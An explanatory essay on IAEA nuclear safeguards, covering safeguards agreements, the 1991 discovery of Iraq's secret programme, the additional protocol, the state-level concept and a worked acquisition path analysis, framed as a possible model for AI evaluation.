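# The IAEA State-Level Concept and Acquisition Path Analysis, and Whether Their Method Suits AI

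## How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors count and measure nuclear material, seal it, film it, and compare what they find with what governments have reported. For a long time the IAEA planned this work from a fixed list of activities for each type of nuclear facility. It now considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, an approach it calls the state-level concept (SLC). To decide what its inspectors must be able to detect, it uses acquisition path analysis (APA), a structured method for finding the technically plausible routes to weapons-usable material. AI evaluators face a similar choice between running separate tests and tracing whole routes to a harm.

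The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) claims only that safeguards provide "credible assurances", not certainty, that states are keeping their promises. The agency also relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from breaking them.

### What a state promises

Most of those promises come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards under a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) with the IAEA.

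A CSA covers all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. This includes material the state does not report, so a government that hides plutonium breaks the agreement. Because the agreement covers only peaceful activities, it leaves one gap. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA and confirms that none of the material will go into explosives.

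Some states have older or looser agreements instead of a CSA. An item-specific agreement covers only the material, equipment and facilities it names, so a state can run a plant unconnected to those items without breaching its agreement with the IAEA. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International lists India, Israel and Pakistan as the three states with this kind of agreement. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which they put forward civilian facilities and the IAEA picks some to inspect. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, and the other 182 had CSAs.

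Many of these 182 have almost nothing to inspect. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a report to the agency's Board of Governors, 95 states with little or no nuclear activity then had a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of a CSA's provisions. Under the original version, a state did not have to send an initial inventory or admit inspectors. The Board acknowledged this weakness in 2005 and revised the text.

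### From uranium to weapons material

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons can split. Mills concentrate the ore into an oxide called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, the feed for an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235. Below 20% the product is low enriched uranium, which fuel makers turn into oxide and load into fuel assemblies. At 20% and above it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), one of the two materials from which states make bombs. Plutonium, the other one, starts in a reactor: some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. It leaves the reactor mixed with radioactive fission products, and someone has to separate it chemically, in a step called reprocessing, before it is any use in a weapon. Both materials then need conversion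 to metal. (Irradiated thorium yields a third candidate, uranium-233, which the IAEA treats much like plutonium.)

Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the stages to watch. The IAEA calls plutonium and HEU "direct use" material because a state can make a bomb from them without further enrichment or irradiation. Natural and low enriched uranium are "indirect use" material. Plutonium in spent fuel also counts as direct use, although the fission products make it slower and harder to work with.

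### Declared material, undeclared material and three ways to cheat

Full safeguards procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, so they don't cover ore in the ground. The state must then send the IAEA an initial inventory, followed by accounting reports as material arrives, leaves or changes form. It must also send the design of each nuclear facility. The preliminary design used to be due 180 days before nuclear material entered the building, but under a rule the Board approved in 1992, it is due as soon as the state decides to build.

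Material listed in those reports is declared, and material the state had a duty to report but did not is undeclared. Inspectors must establish that the declaration is correct, meaning the listed material is where the state says it is and in the stated amounts, and that it is complete, meaning nothing is missing from the list. They can largely check correctness with scales, seals and radiation detectors, but weighing the listed items cannot show that the list is complete. Completeness became the pressing problem after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

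If a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) wanted weapons material, it could divert declared nuclear material, misuse a declared facility, or carry out nuclear work in secret. The IAEA aims to detect all three.

Diversion means removing nuclear material that is recorded in a state's accounts. A state might take spent fuel assemblies from a storage pond and leave dummies in their place. It might take the whole amount at once, or a little at a time over the months between two inventories. It might also hide the loss by falsifying the accounts or by borrowing material from another site during an inspection.

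Misuse means processing undeclared material at a facility the IAEA already knows about. The glossary's example is a safeguarded reactor whose operator inserts undeclared uranium targets, irradiates them to produce plutonium, and removes them. An inspector who counts the declared fuel assemblies will still find them all.

Secret work means undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state, such as an enrichment plant the government never declared. Diversion leaves a shortfall in the material accounts. Misuse doesn't, but it happens in a building that inspectors visit. A secret plant running on undeclared uranium leaves no shortfall, and inspectors don't visit it.

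### The Safeguards Criteria

The Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, are the fixed lists that used to govern safeguards work. They set out which checks inspectors should make, how often, and how thoroughly, for each type of facility and the type and amount of material in it. The agency also used the Criteria to evaluate its own work. According to the 2001 edition of its glossary, inspectors had fully attained their goal at a facility once they had satisfied all the relevant Criteria and resolved in time any anomaly large enough to matter.

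The Criteria rest on a deliberately pessimistic assumption that any state might have everything needed to turn diverted material into bomb parts. Two states with the same reactor and fuel therefore require the same checks, even if one has a large chemical industry and the other has none. This treats states equally, and nobody has to guess at a government's abilities. However, inspectors may spend many days guarding against routes to a bomb that a particular state cannot complete.

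The IAEA uses three sets of numbers to plan inspections based on this premise. The significant quantity sets how much missing material an inspection must be able to detect. The timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors must be able to detect it, which determines how often they return. The detection probability determines how many items they check on each visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert to metal bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
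|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| HEU, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t natural, 20 t depleted) | 3–12 months | One year |

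A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. It differs from a critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction, because it allows for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), it is 25 kg of uranium-235, often loosely given as "25 kg of HEU". That much uranium-235 is contained in 125 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment, or about 28 kg at 90%.

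The timeliness goals, which date from the 2001 edition, roughly follow the conversion times, but they match least closely for the most dangerous materials, such as plutonium metal. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish weapon components well before the next one. It would still have to assemble the weapon, and the conversion time applies only if the workshops and non-nuclear parts were ready in advance.

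For detection probability the IAEA commonly works with three levels: 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). Its formula for the number of items to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items in the store, β is the non-detection probability that planners will accept, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 100 identical cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state needs four cans to reach 8 kg, so D is 4. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must check 44. For 50% they need 16, and for 20% only 6.

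Detection is harder in practice than in this example, which assumes that the thief empties whole cans and that any check exposes an empty one. Someone who took 80 grams from each of the 100 cans would also end up with 8 kg, but every can would still look and weigh roughly right. Inspectors would need more precise measurements to catch this, and the probability of detection would depend on how good those measurements were. A more basic limit is that the formula requires N, the number of items on the list, so it can't be applied to material that a state has kept off the list.

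### The additional protocol and the broader conclusion

The additional protocol (AP) is the IAEA's main legal tool for that problem. The Board approved the model text in May 1997, and a state adopts it through a separate agreement. Under an AP, the state must tell the IAEA about activities and materials that a CSA largely leaves out: uranium mines and concentration plants, uranium not yet pure enough for full safeguards, nuclear waste that is no longer under safeguards but still contains plutonium or HEU, research on the fuel cycle, and exports of specialised equipment and of materials such as reactor-grade graphite and heavy water. Inspectors also gain "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond the usual inspection points, often at short notice, to look for undeclared work or resolve an inconsistency. Much of this evidence is indirect. For example, graphite is not nuclear material,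 but a large shipment of it to a country with no declared use for it would be a reason to ask questions.

As the IAEA told its Board, a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) has the same scope with or without an additional protocol (AP), and the agency has to look for undeclared material in either case. Without an AP, it has fewer ways to do this. It can study the information it has, ask the government to explain, and call for a special inspection if the answers are inadequate.

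When a state has both a CSA and an AP in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, its staff must evaluate everything they know about the state and find no indication of diversion, misuse, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in it. The IAEA first drew a broader conclusion in 1999. Once it has drawn one for a state, it can use longer timeliness goals and lighter checks at some facilities.

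Fewer than half of the states under safeguards have received the broader conclusion. By the end of June 2025 the IAEA counted 138 states with both a CSA and an AP in force. In a 2026 statement to the Board, the European Union said that 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still being evaluated. For states without it, the IAEA vouches only for the material they declared. Even the broader conclusion rests on finding no indications of undeclared nuclear material or activities, so its value depends on whether anyone looked where such indications would appear.

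### Lists of checks and routes to a bomb

The glossary gives a three-step example of an acquisition path, a sequence by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material in metal form. The state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility, and converts the plutonium to metal at a secret workshop. Under the Safeguards Criteria, inspectors verify the spent fuel every three months and can check for undeclared reprocessing at the declared facility. The Criteria include no measures for the workshop because they are organised by facility and the workshop is undeclared. Instead, they assume that such a workshop exists and rely on detecting the removal of spent fuel from the storage pond. This approach is sound for declared fuel but fails if the fuel came from a secret reactor, since no declared item is missing.

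The Criteria were themselves based on an analysis of possible paths. According to the IAEA's explanation to its Board, staff in the 1980s worked out how a state might divert material from each type of facility or misuse the facility, and chose checks that would detect either. They then recorded the checks without the reasons for them. Inspectors came to focus on completing the listed activities rather than on the objectives behind them.

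The IAEA now writes down its objectives before it chooses safeguards measures. According to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*, planners analyse the plausible acquisition paths for a state, attach technical objectives to the steps along them, and then choose measures within the limits of that state's agreement. Instead of asking whether an inspector has done everything on a checklist, planners ask whether the IAEA would notice the state taking each step of each path.

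## Iraq in 1991 and the move from facilities to whole states

The IAEA began to plan around whole states because of what it had missed in Iraq. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspection teams, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information, and the material it did check was in order. In 1990, according to the United Nations record, Pakistan's delegate told the General Assembly that safeguards had proved reliable in detecting any diversion.

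In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons-usable nuclear material and related plants, and asked the IAEA to check. Inspectors could now go beyond the places Iraq had declared. According to a United Nations record from that October, a new Special Commission also chose sites for them to inspect, using information from governments.

### What the inspectors found

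The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the material Iraq had declared under safeguards. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated highly enriched uranium (HEU) out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed the inspectors where it was.

The team found less in the buildings, which Iraqis had stripped of equipment. But at Tarmiya, which Iraq had declared as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a huge electrical supply and many identical distribution cabinets, far more than such a factory should need. After they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha. Experts who had worked on the American bomb programme in the Second World War then studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, and the discs were their magnets. In a calutron, a magnet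 bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve and lands in its own collector.

The second inspection team spent late June 1991 trying to find Iraq's calutron equipment. Guards kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp unannounced. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove to intercept it and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

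On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods (calutrons, centrifuges and a chemical process) and work on separating plutonium. Mayhew (2020), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, adds laser enrichment to the list. Iraq also admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, about forty times the IAEA's significant quantity for that material. It still maintained that it had complied with the treaty and its safeguards agreement. On 18 July the Board adopted a resolution on Iraq's non-compliance, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1992).

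Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and might have cost $5–10 billion over ten years. It had produced very little enriched uranium or plutonium, though. According to *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons programmes, Iraq declared that it had produced 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% at Tuwaitha and 685 grams enriched to 3% at Tarmiya. Together these contain about 67 grams of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kg in a significant quantity of HEU. Iraq had also separated six grams of plutonium.

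How close Iraq was to a bomb therefore depends on how fast the plants would have expanded. Iraq could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993, according to an estimate Mayhew takes from a 1997 report by Suzanna van Moyland for the Verification Technology Information Centre, a London research group. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Counted from the start of 1991, that means mid-1992 to mid-1993, which fits van Moyland's date if building the weapon took a few more months. Both estimates assume a much larger output than Iraq had achieved. Only eight of the large calutrons at Tarmiya were running, and not at full capacity. However, the IAEA reported in 1995 that Iraq had started a crash programme after invading Kuwait, which could have shortened the time it needed.

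The 1991 inspectors did not find everything, even with Security Council backing. After a senior Iraqi general, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Iraq also confirmed to the IAEA that it had done its centrifuge work in Rashdiya, a Baghdad suburb, and not at Tuwaitha as it had declared.

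### Why routine inspections missed it

Iraq bought uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted more from its own phosphate ore. It converted some of this into uranium tetrachloride, which it enriched in calutrons at Tarmiya. It built another site, Al Atheer, for designing and making the weapon. An inspector following the Safeguards Criteria would have counted the fuel at Tuwaitha, but none of the uranium for the calutrons came from that stock, so their use could not have caused a shortfall there. The Criteria listed checks for each major type of nuclear facility, but inspectors made them only at facilities a state had declared, and Iraq had not declared Tarmiya or Al Atheer as nuclear facilities.

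The plutonium is a partial exception, since Iraq made at least some of it in a place the inspectors knew. A press account, the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, mentions three grams secretly produced in the reactor at Tuwaitha. The IAEA looked for undeclared irradiation at research reactors, but it planned its checks to detect 8 kg of plutonium, over a thousand times the six grams Iraq handed over.

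Legal limits explain only a little of the failure. Iraq's agreement covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, and Iraq broke it by not declaring uranium and a working enrichment plant. The agreement was weaker on plants under construction. Under the 180-day rule for design information, which was still in force, Iraq may not yet have had to tell the IAEA about Ash Sharqat, a planned duplicate of Tarmiya. The agreement was also vague about how inspectors should look for undeclared material. They could call for special inspections beyond the routine ones, but Mayhew counts only three formal uses of this power before 1992, all at declared locations.

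The IAEA's working practice narrowed the search much further. The agency aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility, and it drew separate conclusions for each accounting zone within that facility. Staff at headquarters compared what the state had reported with what inspectors had found. This routine did not require anyone to ask what happened in the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha. The IAEA carried out 2,188 inspections worldwide in 1990, but even twice as many of the same kind would not have taken inspectors to Tarmiya.

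The IAEA also lacked information, which was probably its most serious constraint, because even a special inspection needs a place to inspect. National governments held what little information there was about secret work in Iraq. Leads also needed someone able to interpret them. The United States had given up calutrons decades earlier, and some commentators dismissed them as obsolete. Thorne objected that a state indifferent to cost could do a lot with an old method and modern computers and magnets, and he urged inspectors not to rule out any route.

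### Where the Criteria came from

The IAEA had derived the Criteria from an analysis of diversion routes, which Bytchkov and Carlson, both veterans of safeguards work, describe in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (2024). For each type of facility, IAEA staff considered every plausible way of removing at least one significant quantity without declaring it. They also considered how the operator might hide the loss, for instance inside "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded and measured amounts. They then chose inspection activities that would expose each scheme.

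At first the agency used these activities to grade its own work. Inspectors met the quantity part of their goal if they had done everything needed to catch a slow diversion, and the timeliness part if they had done everything needed to catch a sudden one. The edition for 1991–95 also guided the work itself, listing record audits, stock checks, seals and cameras for each type of facility, but it did not state precisely what each activity was for. For example, inspectors carried out checks that could reveal unrecorded plutonium production in a reactor, but Bytchkov and Carlson point out that the Criteria contained no precise objective of detecting it.

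Leaving out the objectives made it hard to see when a check had become pointless or when another would work better, but it does not explain why inspectors missed Iraq's weapons program. The original analysis started with material inside a declared facility and covered how someone might get it out. Inspectors who knew the purpose of every check would still have had no reason to visit Tarmiya. To detect the program, the analysts would have had to start from the bomb and work backwards through every way of making the material.

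### The safeguards statements for 1990 and 1991

In its annual statement of conclusions from inspections, the IAEA reported for 1990 no event that would indicate the diversion of a significant amount of safeguarded material or the misuse of safeguarded facilities. It considered it reasonable to conclude that the material under safeguards had "remained in peaceful nuclear activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for". The phrase "otherwise adequately accounted for" covers material legitimately removed from the accounts, such as fuel burned up in a reactor. According to Mayhew, the IAEA had barely changed the statement's wording since 1979.

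In its statement for 1991, the IAEA reported that Iraq had failed to declare certain nuclear activities and to place all relevant material under safeguards. It also conceded that a state could break its agreement without detection, particularly at undeclared facilities. It blamed "limitations in the information available to the Agency and in the existing safeguards practices".

The IAEA's conclusion for 1990 is defensible on a close reading, because it covers only material under safeguards, and Iraq's safeguarded fuel was where it should have been. But a government could easily mistake it for an assurance about Iraq as a whole. The IAEA added the missing qualification a year later.

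### Correct and complete: South Africa and North Korea

The IAEA now set out to establish whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In February 1992 the Board affirmed, without amending the agreements, that CSAs also apply to undeclared nuclear material. The Board also repeated that the IAEA could carry out special inspections, and it brought forward the deadline for submitting design information.

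By then the agency already had a difficult case in South Africa, which had developed nuclear weapons before it joined the treaty in July 1991. South Africa's safeguards agreement came into force that September, and the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked the Director General to verify that the country's inventory was complete. Inspectors began as soon as the first report arrived, and the IAEA expected to finish this round of inspections by mid-1992. They could check the listed material in the usual way, but to learn whether anything was missing they also had to understand what the country had done before it let them in. According to the IAEA record, China's delegate told the 1992 General Conference that South Africa had had nuclear capabilities for about 15 years, so nobody could expect a complete picture at once, and he praised its cooperation.

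North Korea was less forthcoming. It had joined the treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in 1992. When inspectors checked its first declaration, they found signs that it had reprocessed more fuel than it admitted. American satellite images also showed a store that appeared to hold waste from this work. The IAEA reported that it could not confirm the declaration was correct and complete, and asked for more information and access to more sites. A year later it could not rule out that North Korea had diverted nuclear material.

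Inspectors could sometimes find gaps in a state's account of its nuclear past without new legal powers, by comparing that account with physical evidence and outside information. Resolving those gaps depended on the state's cooperation. South Africa cooperated, but in North Korea the IAEA could only report the discrepancy.

### Programme 93+2 and the additional protocol

In October 1993 the General Conference asked the Director General to re-examine the whole system, and in December the IAEA set up Programme 93+2 to do it. Staff were to evaluate everything the agency knew about a state as a whole, instead of facility by facility. Part I of their proposals contained measures the IAEA could introduce under existing agreements, and the Board let these go ahead in June 1995. Part II contained measures that needed new authority from states. It became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board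 approved in May 1997 and which gave inspectors the wider declarations and access described earlier.

Part I added measures such as environmental swipe sampling, in which an inspector wipes a surface and a laboratory analyses the particles for traces of undeclared enrichment or reprocessing. According to an account on the website of the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the IAEA had largely brought these measures into routine use by the end of 1999.

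The agency also needed a way to sort the new information without relying on each analyst's hunches. During and just after Programme 93+2, it developed acquisition path analysis (APA) and the physical model, a catalogue of the known technical routes to weapons-usable material and the signs each might leave. Budlong-Sylvester and Pilat (2010), in *The Evolution of Information-Driven Safeguards*, give an example that resembles the Iraqi case. An analyst reads in a trade journal that a country can manufacture very large magnets, looks up which enrichment methods use them, and adds those methods to the routes worth checking. The magnets are legal and contain no uranium, so they would never appear in nuclear material accounts.

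### From integrated safeguards to the state-level concept

An additional protocol (AP) gave inspectors new work on top of the old, so the IAEA looked for savings. It combined measures under the AP and the state's existing safeguards agreement into "integrated safeguards", which it began to apply in Australia in 2001. The Board took note of the general framework in March 2002. In IAEA usage, taking note normally amounts to approval.

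Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA could check one step of a route less often if it was confident about another. For example, if it was confident that a state had no secret reprocessing plant, it could check the state's spent fuel less often. The Criteria did not allow this because they were based on the assumption that any state might have such a plant.

Bytchkov and Carlson fault integrated safeguards for applying only to states with the broader conclusion, which left all others under the old system. According to Mayhew, a first broader conclusion usually takes four to ten years. Bytchkov and Carlson also object that, even under integrated safeguards, planners took most of the checks at declared facilities from a relaxed version of the Criteria. This was awkward because the Criteria were based on the possibility of secret plants, and the IAEA had just concluded that it saw no sign of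 any.

The IAEA introduced the term "state-level concept" in its implementation report for 2004. It was revising how it graded its own performance and could no longer judge that performance from facility checks alone. Under the new concept, staff would write a separate approach for each state, based on objectives common to all states. They would start with states under integrated safeguards and later include every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. They would use acquisition path analysis to decide which checks to make and how often.

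At an ordinary power reactor, for example, the Criteria required inspectors to close the nuclear accounts once a year, although the operator normally refuels less often. Under the state-level concept, the IAEA may wait until the refuelling if it is satisfied with its checks on the rest of the plutonium route, including the state's ability to make fuel or targets and to separate plutonium. In another state with an identical reactor, the IAEA might not be satisfied and would keep the yearly visit.

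In 2010 Budlong-Sylvester and Pilat wrote that "checklists and criteria" no longer entirely dictated safeguards. They also warned that the added flexibility could reduce transparency. The IAEA had outlined the concept to the Board only briefly, in its reports for 2004 and 2005, and from 2012 several governments objected to the concept.

### Had the IAEA always had the authority?

According to Mayhew, the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood saw the agency's long concentration on declared facilities as more a practical matter than a legal one. Mayhew takes a similar view. A CSA covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities, so he thinks the IAEA always had the authority to check for completeness but concentrated on correctness.

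Bytchkov, whom Mayhew interviewed, traces the cause to the agreement itself. Its first part states the general duty, and its second part sets out procedures that the drafters adapted from older, item-specific agreements. Facility-by-facility checks made sense in those agreements because they covered only named items. In an agreement covering a whole state, the same procedures left inspectors with a duty to check for completeness and hardly any instructions for doing it. Bytchkov calls this duty a "sleeping genie" that the discovery in Iraq woke.

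On the legal question Rockwood and Mayhew have the better case. The Board affirmed the existing scope in 1992 without changing a word of the agreements, and the IAEA introduced the Part I measures without new powers. When it explained its failure in Iraq, it blamed information and practice, not law. (It did have an interest in putting it that way, since an admission that it lacked authority would have helped any state that wanted to refuse questions.)

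Bytchkov's account better explains why the authority went unused for two decades. Before 1991 the IAEA carried out no inspections in states with a small quantities protocol because they had declared little or nothing, but a completeness check would have tested that claim. The Board would not have needed an Additional Protocol if the old procedures had been adequate.

The IAEA has since combined the two positions. In its report for 2005, it said that the CSA gives it the authority to verify completeness and the AP gives it better tools for doing so. This cleared up a misunderstanding. Integrated safeguards applied only to states with an AP, which had given the impression that the IAEA could look for undeclared activities only in those states.

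## The IAEA's procedure applied to a state with a conversion plant and a research reactor

When governments asked how the state-level concept would work in practice, the agency answered with two reports to its Board. The first was the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), and the second was a longer supplement in August 2014. In the supplement the IAEA gave an example of acquisition path analysis (APA) for a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). The state has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could acquire plutonium in four steps:

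1. Take declared uranium from the conversion plant.
2. Make the uranium into targets at an undeclared workshop.
3. Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor.
4. Reprocess the targets in secret to separate the plutonium.

A target is material that an operator places in a reactor to expose it to neutrons. Research reactors routinely irradiate targets, for instance to make medical isotopes, so a few extra may not look unusual. Libya followed much of this route on a very small scale. Between 1984 and 1990, it made several dozen small uranium targets, irradiated them in its safeguarded reactor at Tajura and separated plutonium from at least two of them in a laboratory next door. It reported none of this to the IAEA.

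The IAEA's example stops at the objectives, but the agency's rules for choosing measures, ranking objectives and writing an annual plan are detailed enough to complete the example.

### Finding the paths

*The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, a paper by Renda, Kim and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes four stages in the IAEA's analysis. Analysts first collect what they know about the state's past, present and planned nuclear work. Then they draw the technically plausible paths, assess whether the state could carry out each step, and estimate how long each path would take.

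To draw the paths, analysts start from the declared facilities and add whatever else the state would need. They consider five ways of getting material at any step. The state can produce uranium or thorium that is still too impure for full safeguards, divert declared material, misuse a declared facility, process material in a secret facility, or import it secretly. Swapping one way for another produces new paths. If the example state imported its uranium secretly instead of diverting it, the conversion plant's accounts would balance. The state could also reprocess the reactor's spent fuel instead of targets.

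For the technology, analysts use the physical model, the IAEA's catalogue of technical routes. Renda and colleagues explain that its indicators, the signs that might reveal each process, come in three strengths. A strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. By this definition, heavy radiation shielding would be a medium indicator of reprocessing, because handling freshly irradiated uranium safely requires it, but so does making medical isotopes. A university paper on separating metals with solvents would be a weak indicator.

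Analysts can also learn more from the absence of a strong indicator than from the absence of a weak one. A state with no shielded cells is not reprocessing, but one whose chemists publish nothing still might be, because it may have told them not to publish. Confirming that the cells don't exist is hard, since a government can hide them or find a legitimate use for them as cover.

A path counts as technically plausible if the state could use it to acquire one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. In the example, this depends heavily on the reactor's size. As a rule of thumb, a reactor can produce at most about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of thermal power. To make 8 kg, a 25-megawatt reactor would have to run at full power for at least 320 days, a 10-megawatt reactor for 800 days, and a 1-megawatt reactor for almost 22 years. The analysis therefore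 excludes the smallest reactors. In 1996, the vast majority of research reactors under safeguards ran at 10 megawatts or less, according to Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm's *Safeguards at research reactors*. The example from here on uses a 10-megawatt reactor, which leaves the state almost three of its five years for the rest of the path.

How long "everything else" takes is much less certain. Renda and colleagues distinguish a state that already has the infrastructure for a process from one that could build it and one that could learn to build it. Analysts can in principle prove the first by finding the plant, but the other two always require judgement. Renda and colleagues note that the American wartime bomb project took less than half of the nearly two decades it would have needed in peacetime, because engineers worked faster and carried out steps in parallel. They also cite a study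 of American intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, which suggests that analysts can underestimate a state's capabilities by about as much as the five-year limit, so a capability they put five years away may already exist.

This weakness affects every later step, because the IAEA sets no objectives for a path its analysts have rejected as too slow. In a later report, Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) concluded that estimates of capability and completion time may be less objective than people had suggested. They called for a sounder definition of plausibility and an explicit assessment of uncertainty.

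### From steps to objectives and measures

Analysts turn each step into a technical objective, which specifies what the IAEA must be able to detect. Every technical objective serves one of three generic objectives that apply to all states with a CSA: detecting diversion, misuse of declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities. The first three columns of the table follow the IAEA's example. The IAEA did not assign measures to this path, so most of those in the last column come from its two reports' measures for similar paths that begin with spent fuel.

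| Step | Technical objective | Generic objective | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the conversion plant | Detect diversion of declared uranium | Diversion of declared material | Checks of the nuclear accounts, inspections |
| Make targets in a secret workshop | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Undeclared material or activities | Study of open sources, complementary access |
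| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Undeclared production or processing at declared facilities | Checks of the reactor's design, inspections, power monitoring |
| Reprocess the targets in secret | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Undeclared material or activities | Study of the state's research, environmental samples at research institutes, complementary access |

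The example ends with separated plutonium. A full analysis would add a step for converting it to metal, with its own objective, as the IAEA does in its spent-fuel example.

Where possible, planners list more than one measure for each objective so that they can compare costs and switch if one proves impractical. Counting the fuel at the reactor would not expose extra targets, but planners have several other candidates. The IAEA describes a monitor that measures the flow of coolant and the heat it carries away, from which inspectors can calculate how much plutonium the reactor produces. *Mailbox approaches for research reactors safeguards* reviews other proposals, including hafnium wires in the core that would record the reactor's power and its flow of neutrons. Its main proposal is a "mailbox", an electronic file in which the operator records each movement of fuel and targets and cannot later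 alter the entries. Inspectors would visit infrequently, at random times, and compare the entries with what they saw.

The workshop is much harder for inspectors to find, because natural uranium gives off little radiation and can be shaped in a small building. Complementary access would help, but only if the state has an additional protocol (AP) and the IAEA has some idea where to go.

The state has to complete every step, so the IAEA could stop it by detecting any one of them in time. The agency still sets an objective for each step, partly because a state can replace one that inspectors watch closely, for example by importing uranium if the conversion plant is tightly controlled.

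### Ranking the objectives

The IAEA has too few inspectors to pursue every objective with equal effort. Its 2013 report describes ranking the paths by their importance for safeguards, then ranking the objectives within each path. A year later the IAEA listed four considerations for ranking objectives in a state with a CSA: the state's ability to acquire material by a particular path, how close the step is to weapons-usable material, how well the IAEA can address the objective, and how many paths the objective covers.

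Suppose the analysts find four plausible paths for the example state. Besides the original path, the state could secretly import uranium for its targets, reprocess spent fuel from the reactor, or divert uranium from the conversion plant and enrich it in a secret centrifuge plant. Undeclared reprocessing occurs in three of these paths. Diversion from the conversion plant, target manufacture and misuse of the reactor each occur in two. Reprocessing also comes closest to weapons-usable material because it yields separated plutonium. Misuse of the reactor comes next, since irradiated targets contain plutonium, while the uranium in the conversion plant still needs much more processing.

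The state's capabilities could change this order. If it has experienced radiochemists and shielded cells, detecting reprocessing becomes even more urgent. If it has neither but its engineers could build centrifuges, the enrichment path deserves more attention. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, suggest that the IAEA might give higher priority in such a state to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The conversion plant would then matter more.

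The IAEA's ability to address an objective is the most awkward consideration. Inspectors know where the conversion plant and the reactor are, but they don't know where a secret reprocessing plant would be. The IAEA did not explain whether such difficulty should raise or lower an objective's priority. A day's work at the reactor will probably achieve more than a day spent searching for a secret plant, which is a reason to give difficult objectives lower priority. But if the IAEA always reasoned this way, it would go back to concentrating on declared sites, as it did before 1991.

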